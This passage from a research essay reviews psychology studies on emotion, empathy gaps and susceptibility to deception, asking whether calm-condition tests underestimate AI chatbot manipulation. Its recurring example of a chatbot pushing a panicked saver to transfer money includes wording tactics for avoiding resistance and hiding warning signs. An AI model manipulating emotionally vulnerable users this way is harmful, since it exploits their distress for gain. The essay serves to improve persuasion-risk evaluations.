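Less scrutiny makes people easier to persuade with flimsy arguments but harder to persuade with good ones. Suppose a well-supported argument moves calm readers by 10 points and a flimsy one moves them by 2, while readers too upset to tell the two apart move by 6 either way. A calm study would then overestimate the effect of the good argument on upset readers and underestimate that of the flimsy one. The fact-filled chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive could lose their advantage with upset people for the same reason.

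Emotion can also serve as a cue. *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) describes research in which people asked how satisfied they are with life consult their current mood instead of weighing the parts of their life. The saver might likewise treat dread as evidence that the bank is unsafe, and would have little reason to discount the dread, since it really is about the bank.

Even careful thinkers can go wrong, because mood biases what they remember. Lerner and Keltner describe evidence that people selectively recall material that matches their mood. A frightened saver might think hard about whether to withdraw their money, recall every bank failure they have heard of, and forget that insurance protected the depositors.

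Both the cue and the biased memory should make messages that match the feeling more persuasive. Fear would strengthen a warning and weaken a cheerful sales pitch. Norris and Brookes, in *Personality, emotion and individual differences in response to online fraud*, propose instead that the match arises because people try to preserve good moods and repair bad ones. On this view, a frightened person might also welcome false reassurance. The chatbot in the example would be more persuasive under either theory, because it first confirms the danger and then offers a way to feel safe.

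### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner predict that fear and anger have opposite effects on judgements of risk, even though both are unpleasant and high in arousal. In their theory, emotions arise from appraisals, which are interpretations of events. Anger comes from a sense that the situation is certain, that people control it, and that someone else is to blame. Fear comes from a sense that the situation is uncertain and beyond anyone's control. Each emotion leads people to interpret new events in the same way until they have dealt with the original problem, so angry people should see less risk and frightened people more.

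In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a study of 973 Americans after the September 11 attacks, found that fear increased plans to take precautions and anger reduced them.

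Later attempts to reproduce the pattern had mixed results. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the 2001 experiments with 780 people. The theory held for optimism about risk in general and about positive and ambiguous events, but not for optimism about negative events or for willingness to take risks. *On the priming of risk preferences* (Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano) tested over 1,900 people and found that priming them with a positive or negative experience had no systematic effect on their attitudes to risk. These failures matter for the savings example, which involves both a negative event and a risky choice.

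If the theory holds there, the saver's response depends on which option seems riskier. The chatbot presents the transfer as a precaution, so fear should make the saver more likely to agree to it. Fear should have the opposite effect if the chatbot offered the same account as a chance of higher returns. A saver furious with the bank over hidden fees might instead dismiss the warning but take a chance on the returns.

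### Arousal and priority

The theory of arousal-biased competition is based on attention rather than appraisals. Sights and thoughts compete for limited mental resources, and some have priority because they stand out, carry emotional meaning or serve a current goal. According to the theory, arousal strengthens whatever has priority and weakens the rest.

Mather, Clewett and colleagues (2016), in *Norepinephrine ignites local hot spots of neuronal excitation*, review experiments on how emotional arousal affects perception and memory. In one, people heard a sound and then saw a brief flash of dark and pale letters. After a disturbing sound, they reported more of the dark letters, which stood out, and fewer of the pale ones than after a neutral sound. In another, the effect of arousal depended on the person's goal. Participants saw a series of objects followed by an emotional picture. The emotion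 improved their memory of the object just before the picture if their task was to recall that object, but impaired it if their task was to recall the picture.

Mather and colleagues propose a brain mechanism for this, the GANE model ("glutamate amplifies noradrenergic effects"). Arousal releases norepinephrine, a chemical messenger, across the brain. Highly active neurons have more glutamate around them, which triggers further norepinephrine release there and makes those neurons even more active. Norepinephrine suppresses activity elsewhere. Some neuroscientists reject this account and argue that norepinephrine mainly dampens the brain's responses. The behavioural findings could still hold even if the proposed mechanism is wrong.

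The effect of panic on the saver depends on what is foremost in the saver's mind at the time. If it is the failing bank, arousal should make the danger more noticeable and the line about insurance less so. If the saver has just read an article about fake investment firms, arousal could strengthen the saver's doubt instead. Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, drew on GANE to suggest that arousal may strengthen younger adults' doubts about an advertisement along with its attractions. This extrapolates far from experiments on letters and pictures, which last seconds and involve no persuader. If it holds, a prominent warning could work better on frightened people than on calm ones, and an inconspicuous warning could work worse.

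### Pressure and resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people resist when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. He called this reactance. It grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat, and people may respond by refusing, doing the opposite or turning against whoever is pressuring them.

Reactance theory suggests that an order to move one's own savings tonight should provoke more resistance than an order about an imaginary $1,000, because control over one's savings is an important freedom. Studies with trivial stakes would then overestimate how well pressure works. Reactance might also help explain why appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change in the DeepMind experiments, although those data cannot show the cause.

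A manipulative chatbot could avoid much of this resistance through its wording. "You must transfer the money now" threatens the saver's freedom directly. "The bank may not open tomorrow" creates the same urgency but attributes it to the bank, so defying the chatbot would not give the saver more time. An angry saver would probably take offence at an order sooner than a frightened one looking for guidance.

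### Where the predictions part

Small changes to the example show where the theories' predictions differ. The table shows whether each theory predicts that the saver is more or less likely to agree than a calm person who receives the same message.

| Saver and request | Visceral influence | Appraisal | Arousal-biased competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panicked; move the money tonight for safety | More | More | More, if the danger is uppermost |
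| Panicked; move it tonight for higher returns | Less | Less | Less, if the danger is uppermost |
| Panicked; move it next month for safety | Slightly more | More | More, if the danger is uppermost |
| Panicked but already suspicious of the firm; move it tonight for safety | More | More | Less, if the suspicion is uppermost |
| Furious with the bank; move it tonight for higher returns | More, if leaving relieves the anger | More | Depends on what is uppermost |

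Reactance would reduce agreement in any row where the chatbot gives orders. The prediction from dual-process theories depends on whether the saver can still read carefully. The case of the suspicious saver is the best test, because Langenderfer and Shimp would expect panic to draw attention away from the warning signs, while arousal-biased competition predicts that panic will make those signs harder to ignore.

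Some panicked savers would empty their accounts without any chatbot, so researchers would need to separate the effect of fear from the effect of persuasion. They could track where the money goes. Hardly any frightened savers would move their money to an uninsured account at this particular firm unprompted, so the chatbot would have caused most of any rise in transfers to that account.

If calm studies do underestimate manipulation, the gap should be largest when people are very frightened about the subject of the conversation, though not frozen, and the chatbot asks for a single immediate act that promises relief. In this case, the chatbot would also keep the danger prominent and the warning signs inconspicuous, and would blame the deadline on circumstances instead of issuing orders. For angry people, the gap should appear when the chatbot asks them to gamble or to act against someone they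 blame. By extension from Loewenstein, grieving or infatuated people should be most susceptible to requests that promise contact with the person they long for.

The same theories suggest that calm studies may overestimate the effect on distressed people of detailed evidence, blunt pressure and requests unrelated to their distress. For example, signing a petition about farm subsidies would not relieve most people's fear. If researchers repeated the DeepMind policy experiments with participants frightened about something else, they might find a smaller effect, even if panicked savers are easier to manipulate.

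## Experiments on how badly calm people predict emotional behaviour

According to Loewenstein's theory of visceral influence, people can remember that they were hungry, and roughly how hungry, but can't bring back the sensation itself. He argues that calm people therefore underestimate how strongly hunger, fear or craving will influence them. Psychologists have tested this claim on smokers, job applicants and students with an arm in iced water, among others. Their results bear on AI persuasion because some tests of it ask calm people what they would do, and because the people who judge which chatbot conversations look dangerous are probably calm too.

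### Predictions compared with later choices

The most direct way to measure the gap is to record a person's prediction and then put that person in the state they were predicting. *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2008) did this with 98 smokers. Two groups predicted the smallest sum of money they would accept to delay a cigarette by five minutes at a later session, when they would be craving one. One group made the prediction while already craving, after 12 hours without smoking and while holding a lit cigarette they could not smoke. The other made it after smoking as usual. A third group attended only the later session, as a comparison.

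Everyone was craving at that session, and the first two groups could revise their price. Nearly half of those who had set it while calm now asked for more, as did a quarter of those who had set it while craving, according to *Trouble Quitting?*, a University of Pittsburgh press release about the experiment. People evidently misjudge future cravings even while craving, and being calm makes the error more common.

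Experience seems to do little to improve these predictions. Nordgren's doctoral thesis on the empathy gap, *Thinking about Feeling* (2007), describes a study of women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia. Most changed their minds during labour, and women who already had children misjudged their tolerance for pain as often as first-time mothers.

People in a heightened state also mispredict what they will want once it passes. In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* (Fisher and Rangel, 2013), people bid for snacks they would eat later. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. The errors came from how people judged the snacks' taste, not their healthiness.

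If the same holds for fear, a frightened person might overpay for protection that arrives after the fear has gone. A manipulative chatbot would then have less need to push for immediate action, as long as it got a binding commitment while the person was upset. This is a large extrapolation from a result about snacks.

Most of this research concerns bodily drives. Nordgren knew of only one published experiment on any other kind of feeling and called the extension of the findings to emotions tentative. In that experiment, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning asked students whether they would perform an embarrassing mime in front of their class the following week for a small payment. When the time came, far fewer were willing than had said they would be. A later paper, *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, adds social pain to the states in which researchers have found such a gap.

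In the mime experiment, calm students underestimated the fear that later made them refuse, so their predictions overstated how compliant they would be. Calm people tend to underestimate how strong a feeling will be, but whether they also underestimate how easily someone could influence them depends on whether the feeling makes them more or less likely to comply.

### Imagined and real harassment

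Fear seems to have made women more compliant in a staged job interview. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women to imagine a male interviewer asking them whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. They also interviewed 50 other women, recorded by a hidden camera, who had answered advertisements for a research assistant's job and did not know they were in a study. Half of these women heard the same three questions among ordinary ones, while the other half heard questions that an earlier panel had rated equally surprising but not harassing, such as whether people found them morbid.

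| Response to the harassing questions | Women who imagined them (197) | Women who faced them (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer at least one | 68% | 0% |
| Left the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Reported the interviewer | 6% | 0% |
| Asked why he wanted to know, or called the question irrelevant | 62% | 40% |
| Felt angry | 27% | 16% |
| Felt afraid | 2% | 40% |

Even the 40% who challenged the interviewer did so mildly. Most answered the question when he asked it and raised the matter only at the end, when he invited questions.

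The harassed group in the real interview had only 25 women, so although none refused, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 14%, which is still far below 68%. The figures for fear are harder to compare because the women who imagined the interview wrote down how they would feel, whereas the interviewees rated a list of emotion words, and the 40% includes everyone who reported any fear.

There is only weak evidence that fear made the interviewees comply. Those who felt more afraid confronted the interviewer less, with a correlation of −0.40, but with 25 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.69 to almost zero. The interviewees also wanted the job, while the women who imagined the interview had nothing to lose, so real stakes might account for much of the difference even if emotion had no effect. The stakes in this interview gave people a reason to go along, but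 higher stakes could make people think harder about a chatbot's advice.

### Sexual arousal and its replications

The best-known empathy gap experiment had far fewer participants and observed no behaviour. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, gave 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, a laptop to use in private. In two or more sessions at least a day apart, 24 of them answered the same questions both while calm and while masturbating to erotic photographs. In the aroused session, the laptop accepted answers only while the student rated his arousal at 75% of the scale or higher. Answers ran from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes").

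| Question, shortened | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you tell a woman you loved her to improve your chances of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
| Would you trust a new acquaintance's word that she is on birth control? | 29 | 25 |

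Arousal changed the men's willingness to take risks but not their knowledge of them. Only the question about trust concerns believing another person's claim, so it comes closest to testing susceptibility. Ariely and Loewenstein expected aroused men to be more trusting, but their average answer was slightly less trusting, and the difference was not significant. One question put to 24 men is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that arousal makes people credulous.

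If men could predict how arousal would change them, they would give the same answers about what they'd do in a heated moment whether they were calm or aroused when asked. Their answers differed, so some must be wrong. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect the answers given when calm, but say they cannot tell without observing what the men go on to do. Arousal might also have made the men more candid, but the researchers think this unlikely because answers to embarrassing questions shifted about as much as answers to tame ones.

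*Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal* (Imhoff and Schmidt, 2014) raises another possibility, that some of the aroused men in Ariely and Loewenstein's study may have given up and clicked at random. They had to change photographs, report their arousal and answer questions, all with one hand. Random clicking would have moved their average answer toward the middle of the scale. On the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected a rise, the average went from 36 when calm to 53 when aroused, which is close to the middle.

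To test this, Imhoff and Schmidt played erotic or neutral stories through headphones to male and female students, 84 in one experiment and 86 in another. The students then answered sexual questions from the original study and questions about non-sexual behaviour that people usually restrain for fear of disapproval. Random clicking would have raised the answers to both kinds of question, but in both experiments only the sexual answers rose. This counts against random clicking and also suggests that arousal does not loosen restraint in general.

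These results are weaker than they first look. Imhoff and Schmidt excluded students who were not aroused by an erotic story and students who reported arousal after a neutral one, which removed 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second. With everyone included, the effect on sexual answers in the first experiment was only just significant (p < 0.05), and the effect in the second was not significant (p = 0.11).

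The figures for all participants are the better guide, because random assignment makes the groups comparable and dropping people for how they reacted can undo that. For example, students who are easily aroused by a story may have been less inhibited to begin with. Imhoff and Schmidt make much the same objection to earlier studies that measured arousal without inducing it.

*Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Wellington, New Zealand, tried to replicate the original study with 91 men and women. It compared the effects of explicit videos with those of clips meant to cause anger, amusement or no particular feeling. Arousal made sexual decisions riskier, but less so than in the original. Bodily measures of arousal did not agree with what participants reported, which makes it harder to sort people into hot and cold states.

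Ariely and Loewenstein also mention, in a footnote, that aroused men took more risks and were more short-sighted in hypothetical choices about money. *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (Jahedi, Deck and Ariely, 2016) later tested such choices with real payments. Before each of 80 decisions, 91 men saw an explicit image and 53 men saw a picture of an everyday object. The researchers paid each man for one decision picked at random. Arousal had a negligible effect on arithmetic, patience, choice of snack and willingness to gamble over losses. It made the men slightly more willing to gamble for gains, and in most of those choices the gamble had the higher average payoff.

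Arousal also strengthened anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a person's estimate towards it. The men saw a random number from 0 to 99 and had to say whether a grid of 100 characters contained more or fewer S's than that. Then they estimated how many S's there were. Of the results in this group of studies, this one most supports the idea that arousal raises susceptibility, because an irrelevant number influenced aroused men more than the others. However, the effect was small, and nobody was trying to persuade the men.

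Jahedi and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that kept people's minds busy by having them memorise numbers. The memory task generally affected behaviour more than arousal did, and it made people less willing to gamble. A user distracted by a crying child while using a chatbot may therefore behave quite differently from an excited user, though neither is in the quiet conditions of a laboratory.

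Findings about arousal and money are mixed in other studies too. Crosby (2021) cites an experiment in which aroused men and women both played blackjack more riskily. But *Romance, Risk, and Replication* reports eight failed attempts, with more than 1,600 participants in total, to reproduce claims that romantic cues such as photographs of attractive people make men spend and gamble more. It also reports strong signs of selective publication or analysis in the earlier literature. Glancing at an attractive face is much milder than sexual arousal, so these failures do not refute Ariely and Loewenstein, but they are a reason to distrust small studies that report desire affecting unrelated decisions. The effect of arousal on sexual intentions looks real but smaller than first reported, and it fits Loewenstein's view that a strong feeling mainly changes choices that could satisfy it.

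### Explaining behaviour after the feeling has passed

People also misjudge how strongly a feeling influenced past behaviour. In the experiments behind *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, which Nordgren's thesis reports in full, 78 students read about a student who had studied too little for a test and blamed tiredness. Some had just spent 10 or 20 minutes memorising strings of digits. Fresh readers rated the influence of tiredness at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, moderately tired readers at 4.8 and very tired readers at 5.5. The fresher the readers were, the more they blamed the student's discipline, motivation and willpower.

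The same thing happened when people explained their own behaviour. Forty students took a memory test with one arm in water at about 5°C. Others took it with an arm in water at room temperature and remembered more digits, so the cold did impair performance. After a break, all 40 heard that they had done badly, whatever their actual score. Half of them put the arm back in the cold water before explaining why. These students blamed the cold more (5.4 against 4.4) and their own qualities less (3.8 against 4.5) than the other half, who had been free of pain for only about ten minutes.

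Nordgren points out that nobody knows which explanation was more accurate. A person with an arm in iced water might blame the cold too much. But both groups had taken the same test, and their explanations depended on how they felt when they gave them. If a chatbot talked someone into a bad decision during a panic, that person might blame their own carelessness a month later. Interviews and surveys about past manipulation could then undercount the cases in which emotion played a part.

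Telling people to correct for this made little difference. In another of the experiments, with 148 students, Nordgren and colleagues told some rested readers to judge the story as if they were exhausted, and some exhausted readers to set their tiredness aside. The gap between them stayed about as wide as before (5.1 against 4.1 for the influence of tiredness). This also counts against a simpler explanation of the empathy gap, that calm people forget to consider the feeling, because the instruction had reminded them of it.

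An AI developer who asks staff to read a transcript "as a frightened user would" is relying on an ability these students lacked. Recruiting stressed readers may not help much either, because further experiments in the thesis found that being in a hot state changed people's judgement only of the matching behaviour. Hunger made them more lenient about impulsive eating but not about other lapses. An employee stressed by a deadline may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting what would manipulate a grieving user.

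### Misprediction and susceptibility

None of these experiments compared how much a persuader could influence calm and emotional people. An empathy gap is the difference between what calm people expect and what emotional people do. A difference in susceptibility means that persuasion changes one group's behaviour more than the other's. An invented example shows that one can exist without the other. Its figures are the percentages of savers who withdraw their money during a rumour about their bank.

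| | No chatbot | Chatbot urges withdrawal | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm savers | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Panicked savers | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| What calm savers predict they would do in a panic | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The calm savers' predictions are wrong by 30 points, but panic does not make savers easier to persuade, so a test on calm savers would measure the chatbot's effect correctly. Suppose instead that the chatbot raised withdrawals among panicked savers from 40% to 70%, and that calm savers predicted both figures correctly. There would be no empathy gap, but a test on calm savers would find an effect of 10 points, while the effect on panicked savers would be 30 points.

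The empathy gap therefore does the most damage to tests that ask people what they would do. The emotional scenarios used by Sabour and colleagues are such a test, since participants chose how they would respond to an imagined conflict. So is any survey that shows people a threatening message and asks whether they would obey it. Respondents may predict that they would resist, as the women who imagined the job interview did.

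Expert forecasts have a similar weakness. *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?* cites studies suggesting that people who predict someone else's choice underestimate how strong that person's emotion is and how much it matters. Training might reduce the error, and experts who rely on records of what distressed people have done depend less on empathy. But when a panel guesses how many grieving users a chatbot could mislead, its members are trying to predict behaviour in an emotional state they are not in, as were the smokers who had just had a cigarette.

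Tests that record what participants do are much less exposed to errors in predicting emotional behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people donated part of a bonus after talking to Gemini, so nobody had to predict anything. The count is a sound measurement of what those people did in the state they were in. It could mislead a developer about frightened users only if fear changes the effect of persuasion, and the experiments on smokers, snacks and interviews cannot show whether it does.

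A few related experiments measure judgement under arousal directly. Landwehr, Landwehr and Schmidt (2026), in *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes*, describe one of their earlier experiments, in which men chose which of two photographs showed a woman flirting with them. Once aroused, the men relied more on her clothes when these conflicted with her expression, and made more mistakes. A similar narrowing of attention could lead a panicked saver to miss the line about deposit insurance. However, the men did the task first calm and then aroused, so repetition may have contributed to the errors, and nobody was trying to persuade them of anything.

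Misprediction could also increase harm without making anyone easier to persuade. In another experiment in Nordgren's thesis, people picked a snack and earned money if they could go a week without eating it. Those who had just eaten tended to pick their favourite, while hungry people tended to pick something they liked less, and more of them earned the money. Someone who feels sure, while calm, that no chatbot could manipulate them may likewise give one access to their bank account, or keep one as the first place they turn after a bereavement. This would raise the share of users in a hot state in the formula for the average effect in a setting, even if the effect on each of them stayed the same.

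## Experiments that induce emotion and then test susceptibility to deception

Researchers can test whether emotion makes people easier to deceive by exciting or angering some participants, keeping others calm, and exposing them all to the same deception. Kircanski and colleagues did this with advertisements that a US regulator had found misleading. Other experiments have made people anxious before giving them bad advice, hurried them through suspicious emails, or frightened them with the message itself.

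### A rigged game and eight advertisements

Kircanski and colleagues recruited 116 adults aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40. Each played a computer game for money, pressing a key as soon as a star appeared. A cue before each star showed how much they could win or lose. The game had eight rounds of 18 trials, and the researchers rigged some trials to produce one of three states.

In the excitement group, players lost a large sum such as $5 early in each round and then won small sums to the sound of applause or a cash register. In the anger group, they won a large sum first and then lost money bit by bit, to booing and buzzers. Players in the calm group won or lost very little on the rigged trials and heard no sounds.

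After each round, players rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt. They then looked at an advertisement for 30 seconds, such as one for a diet pill or a car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they believed a claim in the advertisement, and how likely they would be to buy the product if it were available locally and cost didn't matter.

The table shows how much the aroused groups' ratings differed from the calm group's. The brackets give approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

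| Rating, 1 to 7 | Excitement | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy | +0.49 (0.1 to 0.9), p = 0.021 | +0.50 (0.1 to 0.9), p = 0.019 |
| Belief in the claim | +0.07 (−0.3 to 0.5), p = 0.73 | +0.23 (−0.2 to 0.7), p = 0.29 |

Emotionally aroused older adults were still reluctant to buy, on average. Their intention to buy was half a point higher than that of calm older adults, who averaged a little under 3, but it remained below the midpoint of 4. Younger adults scored lower still.

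The group names are also imprecise. The researchers asked about pleasantness and arousal but not about particular emotions, so the "anger" group may have felt frustrated or disappointed. The calm group may have been bored, and bored people may not want to buy anything. One remedy is to add a group that does the main task with no emotion induction. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), an experiment with 7,000 people recruited through Prolific, included such a group and another that watched a calming film.

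### Wanting without believing

The aroused players were more willing to buy the products, but they did not find the advertisements significantly more credible. If strong emotion generally works this way, a test that measures only belief could miss much of its effect. The experiment by Shen and colleagues, for example, measured persuasion by how far people moved a belief slider. The panicked saver might rate the investment firm just as untrustworthy as a calm person would and still transfer the money.

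Loewenstein's theory of visceral influence predicts this, and the answers of the sexually aroused men in Ariely and Loewenstein's experiment are consistent with it. In the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, conversations changed beliefs more than actions. A developer who assumed that beliefs always change more than actions might treat a small change in belief as proof that a model is safe.

However, Kircanski and colleagues did not test whether the effect on intention to buy was larger than the effect on belief. Only the effect on intention to buy was significant, but the confidence intervals overlap a good deal. The data are compatible with anger raising belief by half a point, as much as it raised intention to buy.

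The belief ratings do at least seem able to detect a difference. The advertisements and scales came from *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, a 2012 study of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This region at the front of the brain helps people judge whether information is true. The patients found the advertisements more credible than healthy people did and were more inclined to buy the products.

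A larger problem is that every participant saw misleading advertisements. Without honest ones for comparison, we cannot tell whether arousal made people more susceptible to deception or just keener to buy anything. A swindler would benefit either way, but the difference matters for the third premise, that strong emotion raises susceptibility. If an excited person would also be half a point keener on a product described truthfully, the deception has not become more effective. Kircanski and colleagues suggest adding honest advertisements for similar products in future work.

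The purchases were also hypothetical, and participants were told to ignore the cost. This removes one of the main reasons to hesitate over a dubious offer, and makes it hard to attribute the result to a greater appetite for financial risk. In the priming experiments mentioned earlier, Alempaki and colleagues found that people took more risk the better they felt, which might have explained the excitement group's answers if they had been spending their own money.

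### The participants left out of the main analysis

The results above exclude 92 of the 231 participants (40%). Kircanski and colleagues removed people in the excitement and anger groups who did not become excited or angry enough, and people in the calm group who became too aroused.

To decide who had responded, they combined the two mood ratings. They first subtracted 4, the midpoint of the scale, from each rating, and then calculated:

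positive arousal = (arousal + pleasantness) / √2

negative arousal = (arousal − pleasantness) / √2

A player in the excitement group counted as a responder if their positive arousal rose by at least 0.5 between the practice round and the first half of the game. A player in the anger group counted if their negative arousal rose by the same amount. The paper describes this threshold as set in advance, but derives it from the average change among the study's own participants.

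As in Imhoff and Schmidt's experiments on sexual arousal, excluding people because of how they reacted can undo random assignment. Suppose that each group contains 50 excitable people, who rate their intention to buy at 3.5 on average, and 50 placid people, who rate it at 2.5. The game has no effect on these ratings, so both groups average 3.0. In the excitement group, the researchers keep only the 50 excitable people, whose average is 3.5. In the calm group, they keep the 50 placid people and the 20 excitable people who stayed calm, for an average of 2.8. The analysis would then wrongly show that the game had an effect of 0.7 points.

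A habit of choosing high numbers could produce the same pattern, since the mood and buying ratings both used seven-point scales. Kircanski and colleagues found no significant differences between the people they kept and those they excluded in the characteristics they had measured beforehand. This is somewhat reassuring, but those characteristics were mostly demographics, mental abilities and attitudes to investment risk, and did not include how much a person likes buying things.

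Kircanski and colleagues report that the effect was "mitigated" when the analysis included everyone, and leave the figures to a supplement. They take the weaker effect as a sign that arousal was responsible, reasoning that people who did not feel the emotion diluted the result. That is plausible, but if excluding those people had inflated the effect through selection bias, adding them back would also shrink it.

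About 55% of players in the two aroused groups responded as intended. If the others answered just as calm people did, an effect of 0.5 points among those who did respond as intended would fall to about 0.28 across the full groups. Given the larger sample's margin of error, a difference of that size would probably not be statistically significant. Only the full-sample comparison preserves randomisation, so the evidence for a causal effect is weaker than the p-values in the main analysis suggest.

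The induced emotions were also mild, according to the induction check. Among all participants in the excitement group, positive arousal rose by 0.69 points in the first half of the game, equivalent to about half a point on each seven-point rating. By the second half it was slightly below its starting level. In the anger group, negative arousal rose by 0.64 points, then fell to 0.37 points above its starting level. A person who has just lost their savings is presumably far more upset, and may behave differently in kind as well as degree.

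The game induced only weak emotion, and stronger emotion might have an effect much larger than half a point. In that case, even this experiment underestimates the danger. But because the game's emotions were unrelated to the advertisements, people may have acted on a slight feeling but would correct for a strong one.

Another analysis supports the first reading. Within the anger group, people whose mood fell further and whose arousal rose more were more inclined to buy. The excitement group showed no such pattern. These are correlations among the people who remained after the exclusions, so they have the same weakness as the main result.

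### Whether older adults react more strongly

In 2016, before the paper appeared, the FINRA Foundation, a US investor-education body that helped fund the study, announced that excitement and anger had increased older adults' intention to buy but had not significantly changed younger adults'. The research team made the same claim in its brief, *Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*. The brief used the same 139 people, but only their answers from the first half of the game. Stanford News then reported that excited or angry older people were more likely than young people to show interest in fraudulent appeals.

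The published paper does not support that comparison. Excitement raised intention to buy by 0.55 points among older adults and 0.43 among younger adults, while anger raised it by 0.63 and 0.35 points, respectively. These age differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77 for excitement and p = 0.50 for anger).

The announcement treated a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another as evidence that the groups differ, which is a common mistake. A more careful summary from the Stanford Center on Longevity called the effects in younger adults "similar, but less pronounced" and added that the age groups did not differ significantly in the overall pattern.

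The paper also doesn't rule out an age difference. Each combination of age and emotional state had only 20 to 26 people, so the estimates are imprecise. Anger's effect on intention to buy could have been a full point larger in older adults than in younger adults, or half a point smaller. The study therefore gives developers no good reason to test emotional users in only one age group.

Older adults were about half a point more inclined to buy than younger adults, whatever their emotional state. This may reflect the products as much as any susceptibility to deception. One was a sound amplifier, which probably appeals more to someone of 75 than to someone of 35, and the researchers did not ask how much participants wanted each kind of product.

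### Anxiety and bad advice

People often want advice from chatbots, and an anxious person may accept it because they doubt their own judgement. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments on this question. The results fit unusually well with the hypothesis that calm studies underestimate manipulation, but there are serious doubts about their reliability.

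In several of the experiments, participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. They then wrote about either a time they had felt very anxious or how they usually spend their evenings. Finally, they saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured how much weight people gave to this advice:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

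For example, if someone first guesses $10, receives advice of $20 and settles on $16, the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

The table combines two of the experiments. In one, participants learned how often the adviser had been right before. In the other, they learned how the adviser earned money.

| What participants knew about the adviser | Neutral participants | Anxious participants |
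|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Right 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Earned money if the participant was accurate | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Earned money if the participant guessed too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Neutral participants discounted the poor adviser and the biased one. Anxious participants followed all four advisers about equally, even though the researchers had told them about the conflict of interest. If this holds for chatbots, a notice disclosing a commercial motive could protect calm users but not worried ones. The difference in how anxious and neutral people responded to the conflict of interest was not quite significant in the full sample (p < 0.07), and was significant only among those whose first guess was below the adviser's figure.

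Gino and colleagues found that anxious participants were less confident in their own judgement, which statistically accounted for their reliance on advice. Anxious participants also did worse on a colour-naming task that measures mental processing, but this did not account for their reliance on advice. On this evidence, anxiety makes people rely on advice by lowering their confidence, which could make them easier for a confident-sounding chatbot to influence.

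The doubts concern the data. According to The Harvard Crimson, an 18-month Harvard Business School investigation found that Francesca Gino, the paper's first author, had committed academic misconduct in other research. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino maintains her innocence, according to Poets & Quants (2025), and has sued the university.

Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from. Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer, her two co-authors on the anxiety experiments, say there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and that they don't know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce the results of any of the eight, so they can't check them, but this doesn't show that the results are false.

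In the conflict-of-interest experiment, writing a short essay about an anxious moment changed how much weight participants gave to advice by about one standard deviation. That is a large effect for such a mild induction, which is another reason to want a replication. Until other researchers repeat the experiments with new data, they are more useful as a design to copy than as evidence about anxious people.

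*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) reported that anger made people less receptive to advice and gratitude made them more receptive. Appraisal theory would predict the effect of anger, since anger brings a sense of certainty. If any unpleasant, highly aroused state made people easier to sway, anger should have made them more receptive. The advice in these experiments was good, so being receptive made people more accurate, whereas it would be a weakness if the adviser were wrong or dishonest.

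### Haste and reliance on feelings

Scams and manipulative chatbots can rush people as well as upset them. In *Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019), participants judged whether emails were legitimate, and those asked to respond faster made more errors. Time pressure can therefore impair judgement of deceptive messages without strong emotion. But an error in such a task can also mean rejecting a genuine email. An employee who panics and deletes every email makes many errors but loses no money to fraud, so a test of susceptibility should count rejected genuine emails separately from accepted fraudulent ones.

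In *Examining the influence of emotional arousal and scam preventive messaging on susceptibility*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured arousal more directly, with wearable heart-rate trackers and questionnaires, and found that it had no influence on susceptibility to scams. They also found that people who saw crime-prevention posters presenting emotional reactions as normal were less susceptible than people who saw one that focused on thinking. The study was exploratory, and its null result cannot rule out a modest effect, but it is useful evidence to weigh against the advertisement experiment. The poster result also suggests that a warning may work better if it acknowledges how the reader feels.

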